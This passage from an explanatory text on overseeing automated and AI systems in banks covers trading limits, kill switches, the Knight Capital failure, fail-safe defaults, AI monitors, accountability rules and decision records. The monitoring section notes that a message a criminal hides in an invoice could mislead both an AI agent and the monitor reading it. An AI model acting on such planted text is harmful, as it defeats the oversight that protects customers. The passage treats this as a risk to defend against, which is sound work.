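Both sides could accept a test based on what the reviewer contributes. If planted errors show that analysts stop a useful share of bad releases by finding out things the system couldn't know, the bank should keep the analysts and give them more time. If they approve hundreds of small holds a day and miss nearly every planted error, the bank should stop counting their approval as a safeguard. For the builder's invoice, the analyst is worth keeping as long as there is time to make the phone call.

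## Limits, stops and reversals when there is no time for approval

The analyst can phone the builder because a bank transfer can wait, but a card payment in a shop has to be accepted or refused within a few seconds. A customer kept waiting at the till for ten minutes while an analyst reads the case will probably leave without her shopping, so asking a person amounts to refusing the payment. The bank has to decide beforehand what its software may do in those seconds, what will stop it if it goes wrong, and how staff can undo its mistakes.

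### When waiting costs more than acting

Suppose a bank's security software puts the chance that an intruder has taken over a computer in a branch at 30%. If the alarm is real, the number of infected computers on the bank's network doubles every five minutes, and each costs £1,000 to repair. The software can disconnect the branch, which stops the spread but costs £500 a minute in lost business until a technician has checked the alarm. If the technician takes *t* minutes to respond:

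expected cost of waiting = 30% × £1,000 × (2^(*t*/5) − 1)

cost of disconnecting = £500 × *t*

The formula subtracts 1 because the first computer needs repair either way.

| Technician's response time | Cost of waiting | Cost of disconnecting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | £900 | £5,000 |
| 20 minutes | £4,500 | £10,000 |
| 30 minutes | £18,900 | £15,000 |
| 60 minutes | about £1.2 million | £30,000 |

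With these figures, the software should call a technician when one is in the building and disconnect the branch at night, when the technician needs an hour to respond. The response time changes the choice because the harm accelerates. If the harm grew at a steady rate, doubling the response time would double the losses from both options, and the same option would still be better.

A smaller action, such as disconnecting only the suspect computer, may be better than either. That might cost £5 a minute, which is worthwhile even if the technician is ten minutes away. The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggests that firms consider automating parts of their response to cyberattacks. It mentions that security agents could fight attacks by other AI agents, and warns that advanced AI can find software flaws faster, which leaves firms less time to fix them.

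In fast markets, the danger may come from a firm's own software, which can send faulty orders faster than anyone can read them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its failure on 1 August 2012 involved ordinary software, not AI. The best account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

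Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a running count of shares to stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

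In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required such a check.

Before the market opened at 9.30 on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

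When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders without registering that the customers' orders were already filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 stocks, and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million. Other investors were affected too. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made over half of the trades.

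Staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. Going back to the previous version, a common emergency fix, works only if that version is safe. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

A firm-wide cap on exposure, checked before each order went out, would have stopped the failure early. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening, in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Its monitoring screen didn't show the limit or raise an alert, and it lagged when volumes were high. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so they would have reached even a $100 million cap in about 40 seconds.

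A simpler control would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight had a price control that rejected orders more than 9.5% away from the best market price, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 orders had arrived before then.

### Binding limits on automated trading

The United States already had a rule against this kind of failure. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject an order if it would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders with an abnormal price or size and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep the financial controls under its direct and exclusive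 control, so a customer can't switch them off. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The rule requires brokers to enforce a threshold with software but doesn't set the threshold itself. SEC staff left that to the broker's "reasonable business judgment", according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

Knight broke the rule, and the SEC (2013) announced that the firm would pay $12 million to settle the first case under it. In the annual review, staff had checked that the existing controls worked but hadn't asked what would happen if the router itself went wrong. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing the wording. A forced test of the firm-wide cap would have been more useful than the review or the certificate, because it would have shown that Knight had no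 such cap.

The EU's rules cover more stages of an algorithm's development and use. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a person designated by senior management to authorise any new trading algorithm or substantial update. Before the algorithm starts, the firm must limit how many instruments it can trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up and the number of exchanges it can use. The firm must record who made each material change to the software and who approved it. Every year, it must test its systems with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. It must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

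ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published a briefing in February for national supervisors, who had been applying the rules differently. The briefing drew on a review that followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. The law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, explains that hard blocks are mandatory and that ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks as well. Hard blocks should take priority, because Citigroup's trader easily clicked past hundreds of soft warnings. The mandatory controls include a limit on how many times an algorithm can repeat a trade automatically, to prevent the kind of loop that caused Knight's losses.

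Exchanges have to be able to intervene too. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), in the FCA's handbook, requires them to have arrangements for managing volatile prices, suspending a member's access and cancelling orders and trades. Exchanges need these powers because a broker whose controls have failed may be the last to understand what is happening.

None of these rules requires a person to approve each order. People approve the algorithm and set its limits, which software then applies. A bank could use the same arrangement for an AI agent that makes payments, although no equally binding rules cover agents in general. The arrangement is harder to apply to an agent that writes to customers or edits files, because a misleading email has nothing like an order's price and quantity for software to check.

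### How each safeguard works and fails

| Safeguard | Trigger | What it does | How it can fail | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit checked before execution | An action would break a limit | Rejects or escalates the action | Some actions take a route that skips the check | Submit a forbidden action by every route |
| Hard block | An action is forbidden or absurdly large | Refuses it, and the user can't click past | Staff split one large action into several small ones | Ask staff to try to get round it |
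| Cap on speed or volume | Too many actions in a short time | Slows or pauses the system | A slow fault stays under the cap, or a busy day sets it off | Replay the busiest day at double volume |
| Hold that staff can undo | An action looks suspicious | Delays it for a fixed time | Nobody looks before the hold expires | Follow test holds until staff lift them |
| Veto window | The system announces an action | Acts unless someone objects in time | Nobody reads the notice | Plant bad actions, including at night |
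| Kill switch | A person or monitor finds a serious fault | Cancels pending actions and prevents new ones | Completed actions stay in place | Stop the real system in a planned drill |
| Step-by-step return to manual work | Errors rise or a safeguard fails | Moves the riskiest actions to staff first | There are too few staff, or they are out of practice | Run a shift with less automation |

Lifting a hold doesn't always undo its effects on the customer. The bank can lift a hold on the kitchen deposit the next morning with little harm. If it holds someone's wages for a week, it can release the money but can't undo a missed rent payment. The bank also has to decide what happens when a hold expires before anyone has reviewed it. Releasing the money lets a criminal succeed by waiting, while extending the hold makes the customer wait longer because of the bank's backlog. It would be better to alert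 a supervisor well before the hold expires.

A veto window can let many errors through. If reviewers open 80% of notices in time and recognise 60% of the errors in those they open, the window stops only 48% of errors. A longer window lets reviewers open more notices in time, but it may not help them recognise a larger share of the errors, and it gives an intrusion more time to spread. Veto windows suit actions that are not urgent, such as a cut in a credit limit that takes effect next week.

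A kill switch stops further actions but doesn't reverse completed ones. The European version cancels orders that the market has not yet executed, so it would have stopped Knight's router but left Knight with the shares it had already bought. To stop an AI agent, the bank also has to withdraw the agent's logins, cancel its scheduled tasks and stop any other agents it has started. If agents share a login, the bank can't stop one without stopping them all, which is one reason to follow the Financial Stability Board's suggestion of giving every agent its own identifier.

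Someone also has to be willing to use the kill switch. A junior technician who can stop all payments but expects trouble for a false alarm will probably call a manager first. The European rules require compliance staff to have access to the kill switch or to be in contact at all times with someone who has it. A bank could go further and promise in writing that nobody will be punished for stopping a system in good faith.

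The Board counts gradually restricting what a system may do on its own as a form of kill switch. Banks will often need this option because staff can't take over all of a system's work. In the earlier example, 30 analysts could review only 1.8% of the fraud system's 200,000 daily recommendations. The bank could first lower the amount the system may release, then require approval for new payees, and shut the system down only if that isn't enough. If the system fails, the analysts should handle the large and irreversible payments while simple rules handle the rest.

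An emergency measure can also block the people who need to reverse it. In one scenario from a library maintained by the UK's Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a forum of authorities and financial firms, an attacker uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls and create staff accounts for theft and fraud. Software that disabled every suspicious staff account would limit the damage, but it might also lock out the security team. The firm can use a drill to check that the team would still have access.

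### What should happen when the system stops

Stopping a system can do more harm than the original fault. Suppose a bank's fraud system breaks down for an hour in which customers try to make 20,000 payments. The bank can let payments through unchecked (failing open) or stop them all (failing closed). The costs in the table are invented, and assume £2 of harm for each honest small payment the bank stops and £10 for each honest large one.

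| Payments | Number | Fraud losses if released | Harm to honest customers if stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £1,000 | 19,800 | £3,500 | £39,500 |
| Over £1,000 | 200 | £10,000 | £1,950 |

Releasing all payments costs £13,500, and stopping them all costs about £41,500. Releasing the small payments and holding the large ones costs £5,450, provided staff catch the fraud among the held payments. The best default therefore depends on the type of payment, and a single setting for the whole system is likely to work poorly.

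The figures don't account for criminals noticing the breakdown. Fraud in small payments would have to rise about elevenfold before stopping those payments became cheaper than releasing them, which is possible if word spreads. The bank should therefore cap the total it will release without checks. Once it reaches the cap, it could allow only payments to people the customer has paid before.

Other systems need different defaults. A trading router that loses its connection to the risk limits should stop sending new orders, since a missed trade usually costs far less than one made without limits. But stopping everything at once may hurt a firm that has bought shares and not yet made the trade that offsets their risk, so a trader should decide how to close the remaining positions. If a public agency's software for checking benefit claims fails, the agency should keep paying existing claimants,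 because it can usually correct an overpayment later, while families need the money for food now.

Staff should choose in advance what the payment system does by default when the fraud score is unavailable, while they can calmly compare the consequences of each option and ask who would bear them. They also need to test this default by disconnecting the score in a test environment and watching what the system does, because the code may not match the written policy.

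### AI that monitors AI

People can't watch 200,000 actions a day, and ordinary limits don't catch every problem. An agent may stay within its payment limit while reading customer files it has no reason to open. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests monitoring which tools and data an agent uses, the reasoning it gives at each decision point and what it counts as success. Much of that is text, which another AI system can read faster than a person. The draft calls this kind of monitoring "AI-in-the-loop".

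The Asian Banker reports that some members of the International Organization of Securities Commissions, which brings together securities regulators, are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems.

The Board holds that "financial institutions and individuals retain ultimate accountability" even when machines do most of the monitoring. A bank can't excuse a loss by saying its monitor raised no alarm. For this accountability to work in practice, a person has to decide what the monitor looks for, how many errors it may miss and what happens when it stops working.

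The main technical risk is that the monitor and the system share a blind spot. Suppose 1% of the 200,000 actions are wrong and the monitor catches 90% of errors in tests. If that rate holds in real use, the monitor misses 200 of the 2,000 errors each day. But suppose half of the errors come from a false assumption built into both the system and the monitor. If the monitor catches none of those and still catches 90% of the rest, it misses 1,100 errors a day, and no one could tell from the test results.

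Two systems can miss the same problem because they use the same model, the same faulty data or the same instructions. A message that a criminal hides in an invoice could mislead both the agent and the monitor that reads the invoice afterwards. Buying the monitor from another company helps, but doesn't guarantee independence. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, models from three companies mostly made the same wrong predictions. People aren't fully independent either, since Anthropic's testers were worst at spotting the dangerous commands that the company's automatic check had also missed.

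Giving the monitor different information is therefore more important than using a different brand of model. A monitor that reads only the agent's explanation will probably accept a plausible mistake, but one that compares the account number with the bank's own payment records could catch it. Where a simple calculation is enough, ordinary software is a better monitor than AI. For example, it could have counted the orders that entered and left Knight's router. The bank should also test the monitor on real errors that customers or auditors found, because planted errors may be the kind its designers already thought of.

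Monitors also raise false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of 200,000 actions a day produces about 2,000 false alerts. At three minutes each, these would occupy 17 analysts, who would soon be as tired as the people who used to approve the actions. Instead, the monitor could automatically put a short hold on actions that look dangerous and pass only the more serious cases to a person. It should be able to slow or stop the agent, but not to raise a limit or approve an action that a limit forbids.

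### When a person should review what happened

Acting without approval makes review afterwards more important, but nobody can review everything. A person should look at the following:

- every use of a kill switch, before the system restarts
- every breach of a limit on total losses or exposure, on the same day
- any automatic action that cut someone off from wages, benefits or their only bank account, within hours
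- any large action that the organisation can't undo
- the actions that a system took while one of its safeguards was out of order
- near misses, such as a forbidden action that only the last safeguard stopped.

Near misses show which safeguards failed, but they are easy to ignore because nobody lost anything. If a hard block stops a £1 million payment that an earlier limit should have caught, the bank was one fault away from losing the money.

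The review also has to check whether other systems could cause similar errors. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday. Knight restricted the operating hours of the system involved, made it stop quoting prices after a trade and added a line to a checklist. According to the SEC, Knight did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders to the market.

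## Who answers for a recommendation inside the organisation

Several people at Knight Capital could have prevented its losses, from the technician who missed a server to the chief executive who signed the certificate. An organisation has to decide beforehand who is responsible for what, or each person involved can blame someone else.

### Doing, approving, owning and answering

"Responsible" can describe four different roles. Suppose the fraud system recommends releasing the £10,000, the analyst agrees, and the invoice turns out to be fake. The system assessed the payment, and the analyst approved the action. The system owner looks after the software, so they should know how often it is wrong and notice if it gets worse. The executive in charge of fraud answers for the result, which means explaining it to the board, the regulator and the customer, and making sure the bank puts it right.

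If the bank confuses these roles, it may discipline the analyst and never ask why the system rated a fake invoice as probably genuine. The bank can fairly hold the analyst responsible for not checking the account number, but not for a workload of 120 cases a day that someone else chose. Software can't answer for the tasks it does, because the bank can't discipline it and the customer can't claim money from it.

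The table shows one way to divide the roles. The approval threshold here is the amount above which an analyst must approve a payment.

| Decision | Who does the work | Who approves it | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or hold the builder's payment | The system recommends a response | The analyst | The executive in charge of fraud |
| Raise the approval threshold | The system owner makes the case for it | The chief risk officer | The executive in charge of fraud |
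| Lower the threshold in an emergency | The manager on duty | Nobody beforehand, but the chief risk officer reviews it the next day | The system owner |
| Install a new version of the model | The provider or the bank's engineers | The system owner, once independent testers are satisfied | The executive in charge of fraud |
| Accept higher fraud losses overall | The senior executives make a proposal | The board | The board |

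As with risk limits, nobody who benefits from a higher threshold should approve it. That excludes analysts, who would have less to review. The provider also shouldn't be able to change the threshold through a software update. The chief risk officer answers for how well the risk department examined the proposal, but not for the fraud losses.

Except for the board, every entry in the last column is one person. If a committee of ten answered for the threshold, each member could deflect blame by saying that the other nine agreed.

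### Three lines of defence

Banks usually arrange these people in three "lines of defence". The first is the business, which takes risks and manages them from day to day. It includes the analyst, the system owner and the executive. The second is the risk and compliance departments, which set policies and challenge the business's decisions. The third is the internal auditors, who tell the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

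This arrangement works best when there is time to object. A risk department can question a large loan before the bank makes it, but can't question a payment that software releases within a second. It can challenge such payments only through limits that the software applies, which means it helps design a control that it is also supposed to judge independently. A large bank can have one risk team agree the limits and another test them, while a small bank may have only two or three people who understand the system.

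Auditors can't check every recommendation from a system that makes 200,000 a day, or 73 million a year. Even if they find no errors in a random sample of 300, about 730,000 of the year's recommendations could still be wrong. The provider may also have replaced the model several times since the audit.

The three lines can also depend on the same information. If each line independently misses 20% of serious faults, together they miss only 0.8% (20% × 20% × 20%). But if the business watches the system through an AI monitor, the risk department reads the same monitor's alerts and the auditors examine its logs, all three miss whatever the monitor misses. If the monitor misses 20% of serious faults, so do the three lines together. The risk department should therefore have its own evidence, such as customer complaints and confirmed frauds, and the auditors should submit test payments as well as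 read logs.

### Model risk management in the United States

Banks were overseeing software that makes estimates long before AI agents existed. Their method, model risk management, aims to prevent losses from models that are wrong or used for the wrong purpose. The bank keeps an inventory of its models, has independent reviewers validate them, and monitors how they perform in use.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced two earlier documents on 17 April: SR 11-7, a letter it issued in April 2011 that American banks had followed since, and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

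The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that a model inventory should contain enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together. For example, if a bank's fraud score and its credit-limit model both rely on the same estimate of customers' income, an error in that estimate affects both. An inventory that lists them separately, without their data sources, would not show this connection.

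Validation normally comes before a model's first use. The validators examine the design and its assumptions, then compare the model's output with actual outcomes. A bank that needs a model urgently can start using it before validation is complete, but should then consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The agencies want "effective challenge" from people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get changes made. A validator lacks that standing if they find that the fraud score is overconfident but can't delay its launch.

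Monitoring continues after approval, because customers, products and markets change. If performance drifts outside the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. Internal auditors assess whether the people responsible for validation are doing it properly, but don't repeat the validation themselves.

The new guidance gives banks more discretion than SR 11-7, which called for a review of each model at least once a year. Banks can now vary the timing and depth of their checks according to a model's purpose and how much depends on it. This makes sense for low-stakes models, such as one that forecasts demand for stationery. But classifying a model as unimportant can also save the bank money, so someone outside the business should check the classification.

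The guidance isn't binding and is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

It doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, which the agencies exclude in a footnote as "novel and rapidly evolving". They leave each bank to decide on suitable controls using its existing risk management. It still covers ordinary statistical models and other kinds of AI, but its definition of a model excludes simple rules with no statistical or financial theory behind them.

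The guidance could therefore cover only part of the bank's payment software. The fraud score is a model under the guidance, but a rule that holds every payment over £10,000 isn't, and neither is an agent that reads the invoice and messages the customer. Yet the loss may come from the way they interact, for example if the agent misreads the invoice and passes the wrong payee to a sound fraud model.

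The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers have to sort out the problems of agentic AI themselves. That is largely fair, although the OCC's framework for examiners, published in November, discusses agents. The consultancy CRA's July briefing, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), mentions that the agencies were planning to request information on generative and agentic AI.

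A bank would still be sensible to put agents in its inventory, even though the guidance does not cover them. Validators would have to test the whole task, including the tools and data an agent can reach, because a good model with the wrong permissions can still do harm. They would also have to repeat the tests when the provider changes the model. The same applies to those models from outside suppliers that the guidance does cover. Even if a supplier keeps its code secret, the agencies expect the bank to understand the design and compare the output with the bank's own results.

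Guidance for British banks has a similar gap. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk predate the widespread use of generative AI and don't explicitly address all its risks, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Mills Review found that firms using general-purpose models will need continuing checks as well as validation at a single point in time.

### The UK's senior managers regime

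Model risk management is mainly about controls, but the UK also makes named individuals accountable for whether those controls work. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Regulators must approve the people in the most senior roles, and each of these people has a document setting out their responsibilities.

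If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can take action against the senior manager responsible for that part of the business. It has to prove that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach, so a bad result alone isn't enough. The "reasonable steps" test depends on what the manager did, given what they knew or should have known.

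Two executives might each oversee a fraud system that wrongly freezes 500 customers' accounts. The first had asked for error rates and limited how many accounts the system could freeze in a day, then got staff to lift most of the freezes within hours. The second had seen a report that analysts were missing nearly every error planted to test them, and did nothing. Customers suffered in both cases, but only the second executive would find it hard to show that they had taken reasonable steps.

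A case without AI shows how the test applies to systems bought from a supplier. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform that a sister company had built, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised the supplier adequately and got enough assurance that the supplier was ready. An executive who accepts an AI company's assurance that its fraud model is safe, without testing it on the bank's own payments, could make a similar mistake.

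No senior manager has a prescribed responsibility for AI, as Addleshaw Goddard points out, so each firm has to decide who answers for what. Responsibility for the fraud system could fall to the executive in charge of fraud, the chief operating officer or the chief risk officer, and each might assume that one of the others had it. Kennedys, another law firm, advises firms in *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* to have evidence of who owns the AI they use.

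The executive who answers for a decision when staff make it should probably also answer for it when software makes it. An AI specialist can advise all the executives in this position. Regulators could instead require every firm to appoint a senior manager for AI. This would make it easy to find the person in charge, but nobody can know enough about fraud, lending and insurance claims to answer for all the software involved. The heads of those businesses might also feel that AI was no longer their problem.

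The industry has consistently supported the senior managers regime. In the Bank of England's *FS2/23*, which summarises feedback on a discussion paper on AI, respondents considered the regime and existing governance structures sufficient for AI risks. The Mills Review reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, no firm argued for changing the accountability model, but many were working out how to keep complying as their use of AI evolved.

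Firms may have supported the regime partly because the likely alternative was new rules. Mills still had a good reason to keep it, because a firm pursuing growth may treat fines as a cost of doing business, but an executive can't so easily pass on a personal penalty. Mills recommended that the FCA clarify how senior managers can show that they took reasonable steps, and how accountability works when several firms' systems are connected.

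### What the FCA said in October and November 2026

On 19 October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice meant to help firms apply existing rules to their use of AI. *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a Latham & Watkins article published by LawFuel, explains that the examples cover governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the treatment of customers, particularly vulnerable ones. Firms had welcomed the FCA's decision not to write new rules for AI, but had struggled to work out how the existing ones applied. A parliamentary committee had also asked for practical guidance by the end of the year.

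FCA guidance warns of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon (2026). A bank can have clear lines of accountability on paper and still rely entirely on a supplier to explain what its AI system did.

Lawyers disagree about how much the guidance helps. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks it does little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that other lawyers warn that supervision and enforcement will follow the failings the FCA found at more than 200 companies. If both are right, executives could face penalties under a standard they find hard to interpret.

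On 24 November the FCA set out its expectations for AI agents on a new web page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that a regulated firm's obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. This applies whether the firm builds the system or buys it, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress.

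WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), a law firm's briefing from April, had already described the FCA as holding that AI does not dilute senior managers' accountability, even for outsourced systems. The November statement applies this principle to software that can move money or arrange a loan by itself.

The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own AI agents. Suppose the kitchen customer's agent had ordered the £10,000 payment. The bank would have to recognise that it was dealing with an agent and find out what she had allowed it to do. Albu reports that firms should consider whether to accept such payments and what liabilities they might take on. The executive in charge of fraud would need a policy for agents that the bank did not choose and does not control.

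### Whether anyone deserves the blame

An executive named in advance as accountable for a system may not deserve blame for what it does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias explained why in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if that person could predict and control it. But a machine that learns changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters, so its makers can't fully predict that behaviour and its operators can't fully control it. Matthias concluded that in some cases nobody has enough control to be responsible in the traditional sense. Society would have to accept this gap in responsibility or stop using such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic.

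In the fraud example, the model might learn from thousands of honest payments that a certain kind of builder's invoice is safe, just before criminals start to imitate it. The customer then loses £10,000 even though the engineers designed the model competently, the validators tested it properly and the analyst followed the procedure.

One reply is that many of these errors are predictable as a group, even if nobody can predict each one. The bank can estimate its system's error rate, and whoever accepted that rate should be able to justify the decision. The same person can also set limits on total losses that apply whatever the cause of an error. Deploying a system without such limits is a human mistake, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular error.

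Matthias's argument also applies less well to a model that stays fixed between updates, because a person approves each version before the bank uses it. It applies better to an AI agent, because the underlying model may stay the same but the agent's behaviour depends on the documents and tools it comes across, which no validator can test in full.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separate blame from the duty to explain one's actions to others and the duty to prevent future harm. An organisation can assign both duties before anything goes wrong. The executive can explain the loss to the customer, arrange a refund and correct the model without having done anything blameworthy. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that people's ways of holding one another responsible are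 flexible enough to cope with AI.

These replies solve most of the practical problem for a single bank. They work less well when one company provides the model, another builds the fraud software and a third runs it. Each may have acted reasonably on what it knew, without any of them knowing enough to see the danger. A regulator can still make the bank answer for the result, but the bank may not be able to explain it. Under the reasonable steps test, a firm can also break the rules without any senior manager being personally at fault. Punishing a manager anyway would be unfair, and would give managers less reason to take precautions, since precautions would no longer protect them.

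### Blaming the nearest person

People looking for someone to blame may choose the wrong person, as the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

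One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although an indicator light had led them to think a stuck-open valve was closed. Another is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to take over.

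The fraud analyst is in a similar position. The system handles the easy cases and passes the difficult ones to the analyst, who has three minutes for each and whose name is on the approval. When a payment goes wrong, the bank can easily call it human error.

Regulators don't always make the mistake of blaming the individual. The British authorities fined Citigroup's London subsidiary for its weak controls, and in Knight's case the SEC also concentrated on the firm rather than the technician. But after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors did not charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone, though, and so was partly at fault.

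*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how people in the approver's position assign responsibility. It surveyed 136 American clinicians with the authority to prescribe drugs. They read four scenarios in which a patient was harmed after an AI system prescribed a drug, and rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. They assigned more responsibility to health systems, regulators and AI companies than to the doctor or the patient, but accepted more themselves when the system had escalated the case and a clinician had agreed with it.

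Clinicians have an obvious interest in giving responsibility to someone else, but they didn't reject it altogether. They linked it to having had a real chance to intervene, which is also the best answer to Elish's worry. Their answers were about imaginary cases, though, and may not match how they would react to a real one.

LaRocco and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility further, according to the source of the uncertainty. If the evidence itself is ambiguous, the clinician who made the final choice should answer for it. If the system went wrong because its training data contained too few similar cases, the developer should answer for not designing it to detect when a case was beyond its limits. In the fraud team, the analyst would answer for a borderline invoice, and the system owner for a new kind of transfer that was absent from the model's training data. This is a helpful starting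 point, but many cases will involve both kinds of uncertainty.

Protecting reviewers from all blame would also be a mistake, because some are careless. Planted errors help to distinguish careless reviewers from unlucky ones. If the team catches 60% of planted errors, a typical reviewer misses any given one 40% of the time, so a single miss is very weak evidence of carelessness. A typical reviewer would miss all of a set of ten only about once in 10,000 sets. A reviewer who does so owes an explanation, provided the cases weren't unusually hard and the queue wasn't unusually long.

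### What a record has to contain

The bank needs a record of each decision, written when the decision is made, because nobody can divide responsibility fairly without knowing what happened. The table shows an example record for the builder's payment, with invented details.

| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The invoice, the amount, the new account number and the customer's earlier payments | Whether the system or the analyst lacked a fact that the bank had |
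| System version | Fraud model 8.3, payment policy 14 | Whether a recent change caused the error |
| Recommendation | Release, with 80% confidence | Whether the analyst followed the system |
| Limit in force | An analyst must approve payments above £5,000 | Whether the system stayed within its authority |
| Reviewer | Analyst 27, with power to hold or release | Whether the person could have refused |
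| Time taken | 25 seconds | Whether the person could have read the invoice |
| Reason | "Customer confirmed the kitchen work" | What the person relied on |
| Outcome | The customer reported fraud 12 days later | Whether the decision was right |

Unlike the approval alone, this record shows that the analyst confirmed that the customer was having a kitchen built but didn't confirm that the account belonged to the builder. Whether that was careless depends on what the screen showed and how many cases were waiting, which are also worth recording. If 300 cases were waiting and the screen didn't show the builder's older invoices, the system owner and the executive have more to explain than the analyst. Recording how long the analyst took but not how many cases were waiting would help to make the analyst a moral crumple zone.

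When a response is automatic, the record should list the reviewer as "none" and name the person who approved the rule that triggered it. Listing whoever was on duty as the reviewer would suggest a review that never happened.

The bank should save the system's output as well as the inputs, because a language model may give a different answer to the same question later. Separate software should log which files an agent opened, which tools it used and what they returned, because the agent's explanation of its own actions isn't enough. Neither the agent nor the people whose work the log records should be able to edit it. LaRocco and colleagues make a related point about medical AI, where regulators often rely on documents describing a system's average performance before release, which can't show why the system later made a particular decision.

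The outcome has to be added to the record later, so the record has to be kept long enough to include it. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems will generally have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That may be long enough for a fraudulent payment, but a borrower may default two years after the bank approved the loan. The records also contain private details of customers who have done nothing wrong, so the bank shouldn't keep everything forever. It should set a retention period for each type of decision, based on how long a mistake takes to appear and how long the person affected has to complain.

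## Who is legally liable when a recommendation causes harm

An executive can answer to the board and the regulator for a mistake without the customer receiving any money. To get compensation, the customer needs a legal claim or a scheme that pays without requiring one. Most of the harm from frozen accounts and wrong refusals is financial, and courts are more reluctant to compensate people for purely financial loss than for injuries or damaged property.

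### One frozen account

Suppose the decorator from the earlier example receives three large deposits from new clients in one week. His bank's fraud system, bought from a specialist company, recommends freezing his account, and an analyst approves the freeze after 25 seconds. The deposits are genuine, but the freeze lasts nine days. He can't buy materials, loses a job that would have earned him £4,000 and pays £200 in late fees. The table shows his possible claims under English law.

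| Claim | What he has to prove | Where it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
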